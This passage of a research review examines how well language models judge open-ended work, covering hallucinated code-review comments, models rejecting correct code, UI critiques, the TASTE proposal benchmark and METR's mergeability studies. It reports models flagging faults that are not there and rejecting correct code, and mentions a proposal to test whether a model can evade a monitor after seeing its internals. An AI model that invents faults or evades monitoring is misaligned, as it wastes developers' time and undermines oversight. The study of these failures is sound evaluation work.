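- Tree of thoughts has the judge look for evidence that the comment is grounded, then for evidence that it isn't, match each claim to the diff, and check whether the comment stays within scope before it decides.

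Tree of thoughts with Gemini 3 did best, with an F1 score of 0.85. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged comments that are hallucinated, with recall, the share of hallucinated comments that the judge flags. Direct assessment reached 0.82 and cost less, at about $0.009 per comment. The worked examples and the step-by-step procedure each scored 0.79, so more guidance didn't reliably help. GPT-5.1 scored between 0.67 and 0.76. The sample had only 32 hallucinated comments, so catching one more or one fewer changes recall by about three percentage points, and the small differences between strategies could be due to chance.

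The paper also reports 67% agreement with developers' preferences, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Developers had rated 557 comments, giving 370 a thumbs-up and the rest a thumbs-down. With direct assessment and Gemini 3, 69% of the comments that HalluJudge passed had a thumbs-up, and it passed 65% of the comments with a thumbs-up. The 67% is the average of these figures. A judge that passed every comment would score 66% on the first measure and 100% on the second, for an average of 83%.

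The published figures imply that HalluJudge flagged 35% of the comments developers liked and roughly 42% of those they disliked, so its judgements were only weakly related to their ratings. This doesn't show that it was bad at detecting hallucinations, because developers may dislike a comment that is true but trivial, or approve of a false one that they haven't checked.

### Asking for reasons and repairs

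Asking a model whether code is correct, yes or no, is very different from asking it for a review. Jin and Chen tested whether more elaborate prompts change the verdict. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third told the model to explain any fault it found and then fix the code. This table shows the results on HumanEval.

| Model | Correct code rejected: yes or no only | Correct code rejected: with explanation | Correct code rejected: with explanation and fix | Buggy code accepted: yes or no only | Buggy code accepted: with explanation and fix |
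|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 34% | 36% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 87% | 84% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 36% | 31% | 49% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

All five models rejected more correct code on all three benchmarks when the prompt asked for a fix than when it asked for a yes-or-no answer. Asking only for an explanation made GPT-4o and Llama reject far more correct code, but Mistral rejected less of it on every benchmark. Longer prompts therefore don't always make models worse reviewers.

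On HumanEval, the longest prompt also made every model accept fewer buggy programs. The models had become stricter, but the tradeoff was often poor. GPT-4o, for example, accepted 4 fewer buggy programs but rejected 77 more correct ones.

The code was the same under all three prompts, so its difficulty can't explain the increase in wrongful rejections. The prompt seems to have changed how readily the models reported a fault. This may matter for open-ended assessments, because "what is wrong with this code?" presupposes a fault. That makes it closer to the longest prompt than to the shortest, since the longest prompt asks for an explanation and a fix only after a "no", which may also suggest that the code has faults.

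Models can also reach the right verdict for false reasons, which a study that scored only verdicts would miss. For cases where a model had correctly rejected buggy code, Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare the model's explanation with the known bug. The explanations identified the right symptom at least 91% of the time, but the right type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. Symptoms are easier to get right because they can be as general as "incorrect output". In one case, a loop stopped at the wrong number, and the model blamed missing logic.

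Jin and Chen reduced wrongful rejections by running the code, which restores the kind of check Willison describes. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passed and the fix added nothing or broke something, they overturned the rejection. The average rate of wrongful rejection fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP, another benchmark. Models usually accepted slightly more programs with bugs as a result.

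Part of this improvement follows from the benchmark's design, because correct solutions are supposed to pass its tests. A project with equally good tests would have less need for a model to assess correctness.

### Missing real faults

A model that says faulty code is correct makes a false claim. Merely leaving a fault out of a review isn't a hallucination, because the model hasn't claimed anything false. In the experiment by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo accepted 50% of the faulty Java functions and 35% of the faulty Python ones. Across the eight models, the most common reason for accepting faulty code was failing to notice wrong behaviour (37% of the sampled cases). In 32%, the model lacked information about other code that the function needed to use. In 27%, the description was ambiguous, which the researchers don't consider a real failure by the model.

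Researchers often plant bugs in code so that they can tell which ones a reviewer misses. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used this method in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* to train and test CriticGPT, an OpenAI model from the GPT-4 family that writes critiques of code. Contractors added subtle bugs to model-written programs and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They were also asked to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Raters then compared several critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written them. They judged whether each critique caught the planted bug, missed any serious problem, or contained a "fake problem" or a nitpick, meaning a trivial complaint.

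CriticGPT and the ChatGPT of the time both caught substantially more planted bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers were paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. On programs with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the programs were short, and the planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than natural ones.

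A model could score well on planted bugs by rejecting almost everything, so a high score alone can mislead. To control for this, Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted and made two copies of each, one with a bug and one with a harmless change, such as a renamed variable or a rewritten loop. Both models rejected at least 88% of the buggy copies. But GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the harmless Java copies and 36% of the Python ones, and GPT-3.5-turbo rejected 46% and 54%. Much of GPT-3.5-turbo's success with the bugs therefore came from a general tendency to reject code.

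### Finding more by claiming more

McAleese and colleagues found that the more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to catch a given bug. Models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. Human critiques contained far fewer invented problems and nitpicks than the models' critiques, and CriticGPT's contained fewer than ChatGPT's. Contractors who edited CriticGPT drafts produced critiques about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented problems and nitpicks.

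Some of the difference between people and models may come from the length of their critiques. Contractors working alone made fewer comments, and raters recorded fake problems per critique, not per claim, so the paper doesn't establish whether a claim was more likely to be false if it came from a model.

McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance without retraining the model. Their system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

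predicted rating + length bonus × number of highlighted passages

A larger bonus produced longer critiques that found more of the serious problems but also contained more spurious ones. A reviewer's hallucination rate therefore depends partly on a setting that its developers choose. If a new model invents fewer faults than its predecessor, it may understand code better, or it may simply report less. To tell which, evaluators also need to measure how many real faults each model misses.

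The best balance depends on what the review is for. OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They wanted it to make only comments with a high expected value, which they define as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The comment is worth making if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. If it would save only 15 minutes, the chance must be above about 86%. A typo correction that saves two minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly right, because checking it takes longer.

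Trębacz and colleagues let their reviewer miss somewhat more faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, since developers stop using a tool that raises too many. They made the opposite choice for checks used in training, where false alarms don't waste developers' time.

When GPT-5 saw only the diff, it found many important problems but raised many false alarms. When it could also read the whole project and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that some false claims come from missing context. In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers' complaints include incorrect feedback from AI reviewers that hadn't considered relevant code or documentation outside the change.

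### Matters of taste

McAleese and colleagues use a form with separate questions about invented problems and nitpicks, which are true but not worth raising. Their main comparison of people and models combines the two, so it overstates how many problems were invented.

Raters agreed more about whether a critique had caught the planted bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. When they compared two critiques of ordinary low-rated code, they often disagreed about which was better, and they agreed more when the code contained a planted bug with a written description. A planted bug therefore gives raters something definite to check a critique against, but it can't show whether the rest of the critique is useful.

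Crupi and colleagues also tested more subjective judgements. Nine people rated 1,163 short summaries of code, with three people rating each one, and models rated the same summaries. GPT-4-turbo's ratings of how completely a summary covered the code agreed fairly well with the median human rating (0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement on conciseness and readability was lower, at 0.29 to 0.44. The model's judgements of whether code was correct agreed even less with the tests, at 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python.

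By these measures, GPT-4-turbo did better on the more open-ended task. The comparison is rough because the researchers used different statistics for the two tasks, and summaries may be easier to judge than code. The model could also match human ratings while giving false reasons. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that models do worst on tasks without an answer key.

### What developers do with review comments

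Researchers often measure whether developers act on an AI reviewer's comments, because in everyday use nobody plants bugs or checks every claim. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 54,713 comments that AI reviewers had left on 341 open-source Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. Trębacz and colleagues report a stricter measure from inside OpenAI, where developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

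The remaining comments are not necessarily false. Only about 7% of the unresolved comments in the open-source projects received any reply, so nobody knows why developers left most of them open. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of the discussions that did take place. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment but hadn't marked it as resolved. In another 112, the developer said the code was intentional, usually because it suited the project or behaved as expected. In 25, the developer postponed acting on the suggestion.

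Developers rejected 67 of the 470 comments as incorrect, and in 12 more cases they pointed out that the code already dealt with the problem. Together, these make up about one in six comments. The researchers labelled only four comments as hallucinations, but they reserved the term for suggestions based on invented features of the code. Many of the other 63 incorrect comments would also count as unfounded claims. The true share could be higher, because 39 discussions challenged the comment without settling who was right. These figures don't give a rate for AI review comments in general, because comments that start an argument are unlikely to be typical.

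A comment can also be marked as resolved without being true. Developers can close a discussion without changing anything, or make a change that doesn't fix the problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) used simulated project histories to test a rule that counts a comment as resolved once the lines it refers to have changed. The rule counted the problem as solved in 73% of the cases where it was still present. Real projects may differ, but the experiment shows that such a rule can count reformatting a line as a fix.

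None of these studies compares how often models make unfounded claims when answering open-ended and checkable questions about the same code. The field data allow a rough comparison by topic. By the counts that Cynthia and colleagues publish, developers acted on about 74% of comments about documentation, structure, naming and similar matters, and about 67% of comments about how the code works. This difference does not establish that models are more reliable on the first group of topics, because a developer can accept a new variable name in seconds without deciding whether the old one would have misled anyone, while accepting a reported bug usually means first finding out whether it exists.

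## Judgements of design and research proposals

A critique of a screen design, like a code review, mixes claims that anyone can check with a verdict on which experienced people often disagree. Research proposals are even harder to judge, because nobody can see whether a project works until someone has carried it out. Researchers usually test a model on both tasks by comparing its verdicts with experts' verdicts. The score then depends on how much the experts agree with one another, and it doesn't show whether the model's reasons are true.

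### Faults that aren't on the screen

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Automatic Feedback on UI Mockups with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 check mock-ups of phone screens against published design guidelines. Three designers rated 52% of its suggestions for 51 mock-ups as accurate, 19% as partially accurate and 29% as not accurate.

"Accurate" covered both facts and preferences, so the 29% isn't a hallucination rate. For example, one suggestion was that text labels would make a group of icons more user-friendly, and designers can reasonably disagree about that. The three raters' agreement on accuracy was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.11.

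Some of the errors were factual. GPT-4 worked only from a text description of the screen, which listed each element's position, size and colour. In one case it reported that some photos overlapped when they didn't. The description gave the rectangle around each photo, and those rectangles did overlap. The square frames around two round photos, for example, can overlap at the corners while the photos themselves stay apart. The claim matched the model's input but not the screen, so an evaluator who checked it against the input would have accepted it.

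Other suggestions were true but useless. One GPT-4 suggestion correctly described the line under one tab as thicker than the line under another and recommended making them consistent, but the thicker line showed which tab was selected. Some designers rated this suggestion as accurate, but all three who saw it gave it the lowest score for helpfulness.

Two further results resemble problems with code reviews. When designers fixed the faults and ran the tool again, the share of inaccurate suggestions rose from 20% to 35%. GPT-4 kept searching for violations when fewer were left to find. Also, when a designer dismissed a suggestion, GPT-4 sometimes made it again and cited a different guideline. This happened to five of the 12 designers in that part of the study. It looks like what the indifference view predicts, since the complaint stayed the same while the reason changed, but a single fault,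 such as an unlabelled icon, can also break two guidelines.

Duan and colleagues also asked 12 experts to find faults in 12 mock-ups, with six experts examining each. Together, GPT-4 and the experts found 100 distinct faults. GPT-4 missed 62 of them, including a sleep chart labelled with a sum of money, and the experts missed nine. About 60% of GPT-4's reported faults were helpful, compared with 83% for the average expert. But this comparison favours the experts, because their findings made up most of the answer key.

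Later evaluations still found invented or misread faults. In *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (2025), 24.3% of the issues GPT-4o reported were false positives. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025) describes a model-based system that found 73% and 77% of the usability problems in two apps, while five experts together found 57% and 63%. These percentages do not account for any false problems the system reported. The system also sometimes had trouble recognising parts of the interface.

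Training can reduce mistakes about what a screen contains or how it works. *Reasoning for Mobile User Experience with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) introduces a test of 2,000 questions about screenshots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 65.5% correctly, and a much smaller model trained for the task answered 79.6%. This fits the ordinary-error view, although the test has checkable answers and doesn't involve writing critiques.

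*Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) comes closer to measuring hallucination in critiques. Its agents use a website before they criticise it, so raters can check each critique against the site and the record of what the agent did. A critique is valid if the problem exists on the site and the agent came across it. It is partially valid if the problem doesn't exist but the critique follows from what happened to the agent. For example, an agent that clicked in the wrong place might report that a button was broken. After training, the agent made fewer partially valid and invalid critiques. Although these definitions are fairly factual, agreement between raters was low (kappa = 0.29).

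### How far designers agree

Professional designers often prefer different screens. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) showed 20 of them the same 600 pairs of phone screens and asked which screen they preferred in each pair. On average, two designers made the same choice 62.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They agreed most about forms (72%) and least about screens such as logins and media players (54% to 57%).

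To find out why, Peng and colleagues asked 13 of the designers to explain their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. Some wanted a calm screen with few options, while others wanted more information in one view. They also differed over light and dark colour schemes, decorative images, and whether one main button should dominate. The designers valued different things, so a model could describe both screens perfectly and still disagree with about half the designers.

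GPT-5 matched an individual designer's choice 57.7% of the time without any examples. A small model trained on 360 of one designer's choices matched that designer 60.2% of the time, compared with 56.7% when it was trained on the same number of choices from all 20 designers. The gain is small, but it suggests that some of the disagreement between designers is stable personal taste rather than carelessness.

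It is tempting to treat the 62.4% as a ceiling for models, but a model can exceed it. Suppose designers split 75 to 25 on every pair. Two randomly chosen designers would then agree

0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%

of the time. A model that always picked the majority's favourite would match a random designer 75% of the time. Agreement between two experts therefore shows how well another expert would do, which is a useful yardstick but not the best possible score.

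The difficulty of the pairs also matters. *MLLM as a UI Judge* (Luera, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) compared three older models' judgements with average ratings from crowd workers who weren't design experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each chose the higher-rated interface about 60% of the time. They did only slightly better than chance when the two ratings were close, but chose the higher-rated interface about 90% of the time when the ratings were far apart. The same model could therefore score anywhere in that range, depending on how many close pairs a benchmark contains.

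A model can predict design ratings accurately without being able to tell good designs from bad ones. Claude's predictions of how comfortable people would feel with an interface were off by an average of only 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, but its ranking of the interfaces had almost no relationship to people's ranking. The average human rating for comfort was 6.27, so a model could come close by giving every interface about a 6.

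### How TASTE measures judgement of research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic, tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote three short proposals for each of 45 research questions. One proposal would test whether a model can evade a monitoring system more easily if it has seen how the system behaves from the inside.

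Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field judged the proposals, and four were assigned to each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and reported weak, medium or strong confidence for each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. This table shows how often researchers from different pairs agreed about proposals for the same question.

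| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed only slightly more often than chance. Agreement didn't improve overall after discussion, and rose only for judgements that researchers held with strong confidence, where it reached 68%. Averaging two discussion partners' first scores gave 57%, so the conversations seem to have added something that averaging didn't. However, the 68% is based on only 58 comparisons.

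Baig and colleagues used a model to classify 129 disagreements from the recorded conversations by main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct mistakes like these. Rereading the proposal wouldn't settle the 23% in which the researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, or the 21% in which they weighed importance, practicality and novelty differently.

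Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that met three conditions:

- One researcher had judged both with strong confidence after discussion.
- That researcher's scores for the two differed by at least two points.
- Neither proposal appeared in more than ten pairs.

The first two conditions left 166 pairs, and the third reduced them to 92. Most of these pairs combine proposals written for different questions.

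### What the filtering gains and loses

The filtering makes the labels more reliable. Among confident judgements made after discussion, requiring a two-point gap raised agreement from 68% to 83% for proposals on the same question, and from 64% to 79% for proposals on different questions. For the final 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement at 77%. Without filtering, it would have been impossible to tell whether a model that scored 53% was as good as the researchers or was guessing.

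Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues estimated the 77% by drawing a score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion and checking which was higher. This tends to understate agreement slightly, since one researcher may give a 3 to a proposal that another would give a 4. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

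The scoring method may also matter. In *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark*, eight experts both scored images and compared them directly, and the rankings implied by their scores agreed poorly with their direct comparisons. TASTE's labels also come from scores, but the two-point gap should remove many of the doubtful cases.

The filtering removes close decisions, such as the choice between a proposal scored 4 and one scored 5, which someone with a shortlist of good proposals has to make. It also removes questions on which the researchers remained unsure. Only six of the ten researchers supplied the final labels, and one of them supplied 38 of the 92. A model could therefore lose points for not sharing that person's taste, although other researchers' scores mostly support the labels.

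A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and another hour to discuss them. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with experts' fairly quick opinions.

### Reading a score of 60%

Claude Fable 5 had the highest score of the 19 models tested, at 60%. On an exam with an answer key, 60% would mean that it got most questions right. Here, a coin flip would score 50% and another researcher about 77%. The share of the distance from chance to human agreement that the model covers is

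(60 − 50) / (77 − 50) = 10 / 27 = 37%

So Fable 5 covers 10 of the 27 points. The same calculation for other results shows how much the answer depends on human agreement. The third row comes from an earlier Stanford experiment, described in *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*.

| Judgement | Model | Model's agreement | Human agreement | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE, all 92 pairs | Fable 5 | 60% | 77% | 37% |
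| Phone screens (Peng and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 57.7% | 62.4% | 62% |
| Research ideas | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.3% | 56.1% | 54% |
| TASTE, without the four commonest proposals | Fable 5 | 62% | 70% | 60% |

GPT-5 appears closer to human performance on phone screens than Fable 5 does on TASTE, even though GPT-5's score is lower, mainly because designers agree so little that human performance is not far above chance. In the Stanford experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beats a coin flip by 3.3 points, which is over half the gap between chance and human performance. Closing a large share of this gap can therefore mean that the model is good or that the experts are inconsistent, so it is safer to report the chance, model and human scores together.

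TASTE's 37% is also imprecise. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on each model's score is about ten points either way, so Fable 5's true score could be anywhere from chance to 70%. Picking the best of many models also inflates the top score. If 19 models guessed independently at random, the best would score about 60% on average. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it used more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time, which is some evidence that it wasn't just guessing.

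The ranking of models is even less certain. For the main results, the models predicted the score that a particular, anonymised researcher gave. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own judgement instead, Fable 5 stayed at 60%, but Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%. In a separate test that added examples of the researchers' earlier judgements to the prompt, Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, while Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%.

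It is fairly clear that the models scored low partly because they often applied the wrong criterion. The instructions, given to both researchers and models, were to judge the proposals' quality and not how well they answered the research question. Yet on pairs written for the same question, 42% of the models' justifications rested mainly on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% on pairs written for different questions. Hiding the question improved five leading models by an average of 17 points on the same-question pairs, though there were only 18 of these. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs when it could see the questions, so its overall score may understate how well it judges proposals when it applies the right criterion.

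### Judging arguments instead of proposals

In the same month that several models scored near chance on TASTE, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reported a much more favourable result on a related kind of work. The index combines three benchmarks to test reasoning about questions that nobody can practically settle by experiment or proof, such as many questions in philosophy and about the future of AI.

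LMCA, which makes up 60% of the index, contains 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts. Models rate each argument's quality using a detailed rubric, and their score depends on how closely their ratings match human ratings. Raters can judge an argument without deciding whether the position it argues against is true. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the arguments, and other researchers independently rated some of them.

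ACCoRD, which makes up 20%, checks whether a model's opinions are logically consistent. For example, a model shouldn't say an event has a 30% chance of happening and a 40% chance of happening together with another event. The final 20% comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions that have correct answers and cover decision theory, the study of rational choice.

Cooper and colleagues set random guessing at 0 and the highest possible score at 100. Because human ratings are noisy, they estimate from rater agreement that even a perfect judge of arguments would score only about 85 on LMCA. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about

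0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6, or about 81% of the distance from random guessing to the estimated ceiling. In TASTE's main test, it covered 1 of the 27 points. Part of the difference arises because two fifths of the index doesn't depend on matching anyone's opinion. Fable 5 answered 98% of DTBench's questions correctly. LMCA also gives models a written argument and a detailed rubric, whereas judging a proposal requires predicting what an experiment would find and whether the result would matter. So a model's skill at one open-ended task may be a poor guide to its skill at another.

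LMCA and TASTE also treat noisy human opinion differently. LMCA estimates the score an ideal judge would get when graded against imperfect ratings, while TASTE's 77% estimates the score other researchers would get. An ideal judge might score above 77% on TASTE, just as a model that always predicted the majority opinion could score higher than an individual designer.

### Agreement without true reasons

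Suppose an expert prefers proposal A to proposal B because A addresses a more important problem. One model also prefers A, but its stated reason is that B has no comparison group, when B's second paragraph describes one. Another model describes both proposals accurately but prefers B because it would be easier to carry out. A benchmark like TASTE would mark the first model right and the second wrong, even though only the first made an unfounded claim.

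TASTE can't show how often this happens. Its models wrote 80 to 120 words of reasons before each verdict but were scored only on the verdict. Baig and colleagues analysed whether the reasons depended on the research question, not whether they described the proposals correctly. The comparisons of screen preferences have the same limitation. Of these studies, only those that rate individual critiques give any idea of how often the reasons are false, and their categories often mix false claims with unwelcome advice.

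Some of the models' reasons in TASTE show how a model could agree more with researchers without judging proposals better. When the prompt included examples of the researchers' earlier scores, models often looked for simple patterns in each researcher's taste. One model described a researcher as "a conservative scorer who clusters at 3" and compared the new proposals with techniques that researcher had liked before. This may be a sensible way to predict a researcher's scores, but it would work even if the researcher's views were wrong.

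Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The models' answers correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match) but, for most models, hardly at all with their own preferences. A model might therefore agree with the researchers more often if it gave novelty more weight, without learning anything new about the proposals or correcting any false claims in its reasons.

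Expert opinion can also be wrong. *Investigating Multimodal Large Language Models to Support Usability Evaluation* (2025) acknowledges that expert assessments of usability aren't an objective ground truth. If models have learned a mistaken belief from what experts wrote, their agreement with experts will be high even though both are wrong.

One alternative is to compare a model's verdicts with outcomes. *Do MLLMs Capture How Interfaces Guide User Behavior?* uses 300 pairs of interfaces that companies had tested on users, and counts the design that led more people to act as the better one. *TastyBench* ranks research papers by how quickly they gather citations. These outcomes don't depend on a panel's taste, but they measure something narrower than quality. A confusing button might get more clicks, and a paper can attract citations because its topic is fashionable. A model can also predict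 the winner correctly and give a false reason for it.

The reasons therefore need a separate check. *Usability Analysis of Configurator User Interfaces with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) has reviewers watch a recording of the interface and judge separately whether each reported problem is genuine and whether the proposed fix is appropriate. A reviewer may decide that a problem isn't genuine either because it isn't visible on the screen or because it doesn't seem to matter. Asking first whether the screen shows what the critique describes would separate false claims from differences of opinion. For a research proposal, reviewers could similarly check each claim in the critique against the proposal's text.

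## How useful models are on work that needs judgement

Usefulness has to be measured separately from accuracy, because an assessment with no false claims can still tell readers only what they already knew, and one with several may be worth having if it also finds a serious fault. Most of the evidence on usefulness comes from studies in which people judged work that models had produced, such as code changes, charts and research plans, rather than models' assessments of someone else's work. Producing work and assessing it are different skills, but they overlap. For example, a model that doesn't know what documentation a project needs will struggle both to write it and to notice that it is missing.

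### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready

In the clearest studies, automatic tests check what a piece of code does, and a person decides whether the project should accept that same code. In open-source projects, maintainers make this decision, and programmers call accepting a change "merging" it.

For its 2025 research update, METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent never saw the maintainers' tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then checked 15 of its submissions for five kinds of failure and found that none was ready to merge without changes.

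| Failure | Among 11 submissions that failed the tests | Among 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| No adequate tests for major parts of the task | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

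Every submission had at least three of the five failures. The submissions that passed the tests had about as many problems outside core functionality as those that failed, although four submissions are too few to show much.

Many of these faults would be easy to fix. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. That is about a third of the time the maintainers took to do the work themselves. METR calls the estimates very rough. Its staff could also compare submissions with the maintainers' own solutions, which a developer delegating a task to an agent wouldn't have.

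Both projects have very high standards, and METR used a basic agent, so a team building a small internal tool might have accepted some of this code. But the result may help explain why AI tools slowed experienced developers down in the earlier METR trial that the tasks came from, even though models of the time could already pass tests on tasks of about this length. Developers could have spent some of the extra time repairing code that worked but wasn't ready.

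In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison in which maintainers made the decision. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told whether a person or a model had written them. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, had produced the changes as attempts at problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems with tests. The tests had passed 265 of the changes. METR used the other 31 to check whether the tests were rejecting good code, and found that this happened on only one of 27 problems.

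Maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68%. METR used this figure to adjust the models' results:

adjusted rate = share accepted / 0.68

If maintainers would accept a model's code on 34% of the problems, its adjusted rate is 50%. Even after this adjustment, they would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below their test scores, and their unadjusted rates were 35 points below.

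The adjustment could be too small or too large. METR notes that maintainers may have recognised some of the human-written changes, which would make 68% too high and the models' adjusted rates too low. The maintainers also judged the human-written changes they rejected to be, on average, 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR therefore tried a more lenient standard that counted any change at least 80% of the way there as a success. The models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores.

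The models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would usually get comments from the maintainers and revise the code. METR therefore claims only that a test score on its own can make models look more useful than they are, not that they can't write mergeable code. A comment like "you forgot the documentation" might be enough to fix many of the problems, but someone would still have to notice what was missing.

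### Whether judgement lags behind

METR found what it considers weak evidence that models are improving faster at passing tests than at satisfying people, which would widen the gap between the two with each generation. It estimates that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When only the models that led the field at their release are included, the difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12. For scikit-learn, one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

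Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, acceptance barely rose, but many attempts went from failing the tests to being rejected only for quality problems. Between Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality, which no test suite measures. So models got better at an open-ended part of the work, as the ordinary-error view predicts. But skill at passing tests doesn't seem to bring this improvement automatically, because GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

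In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These three measures mainly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check.

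The fourth measure, from the programming benchmark WeirdML, complicates this explanation. A computer can also score WeirdML automatically, but the results show no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained much for such restricted conditions. If so, progress depends on what developers train for as well as on how easy the answers are to check. But the data cover only about a year of models before the change, so an acceleration could be hard to detect.

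### The position in late 2026

The newest model in METR's merge study came out in September 2025, and models have become much more capable since then. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. These were projects where progress is easy to verify, such as rebuilding an existing program or searching for security holes. The agents were significantly weaker when a task required strategic judgement or anticipating an adversary.

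The contrast also appears within a single model. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise.

METR rates models by the length of task they can complete, measured by how long it takes people. In 2025, it estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about half of the tasks that take people an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take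 people far longer than the original ones, and some of the models' abilities are still improving exponentially.

METR also included tasks that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

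Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are what METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with a finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. The bar might, for instance, be a competent draft that METR still wouldn't choose to develop. If so, models have improved a good deal at designing evaluations but haven't yet saved METR's researchers any work.

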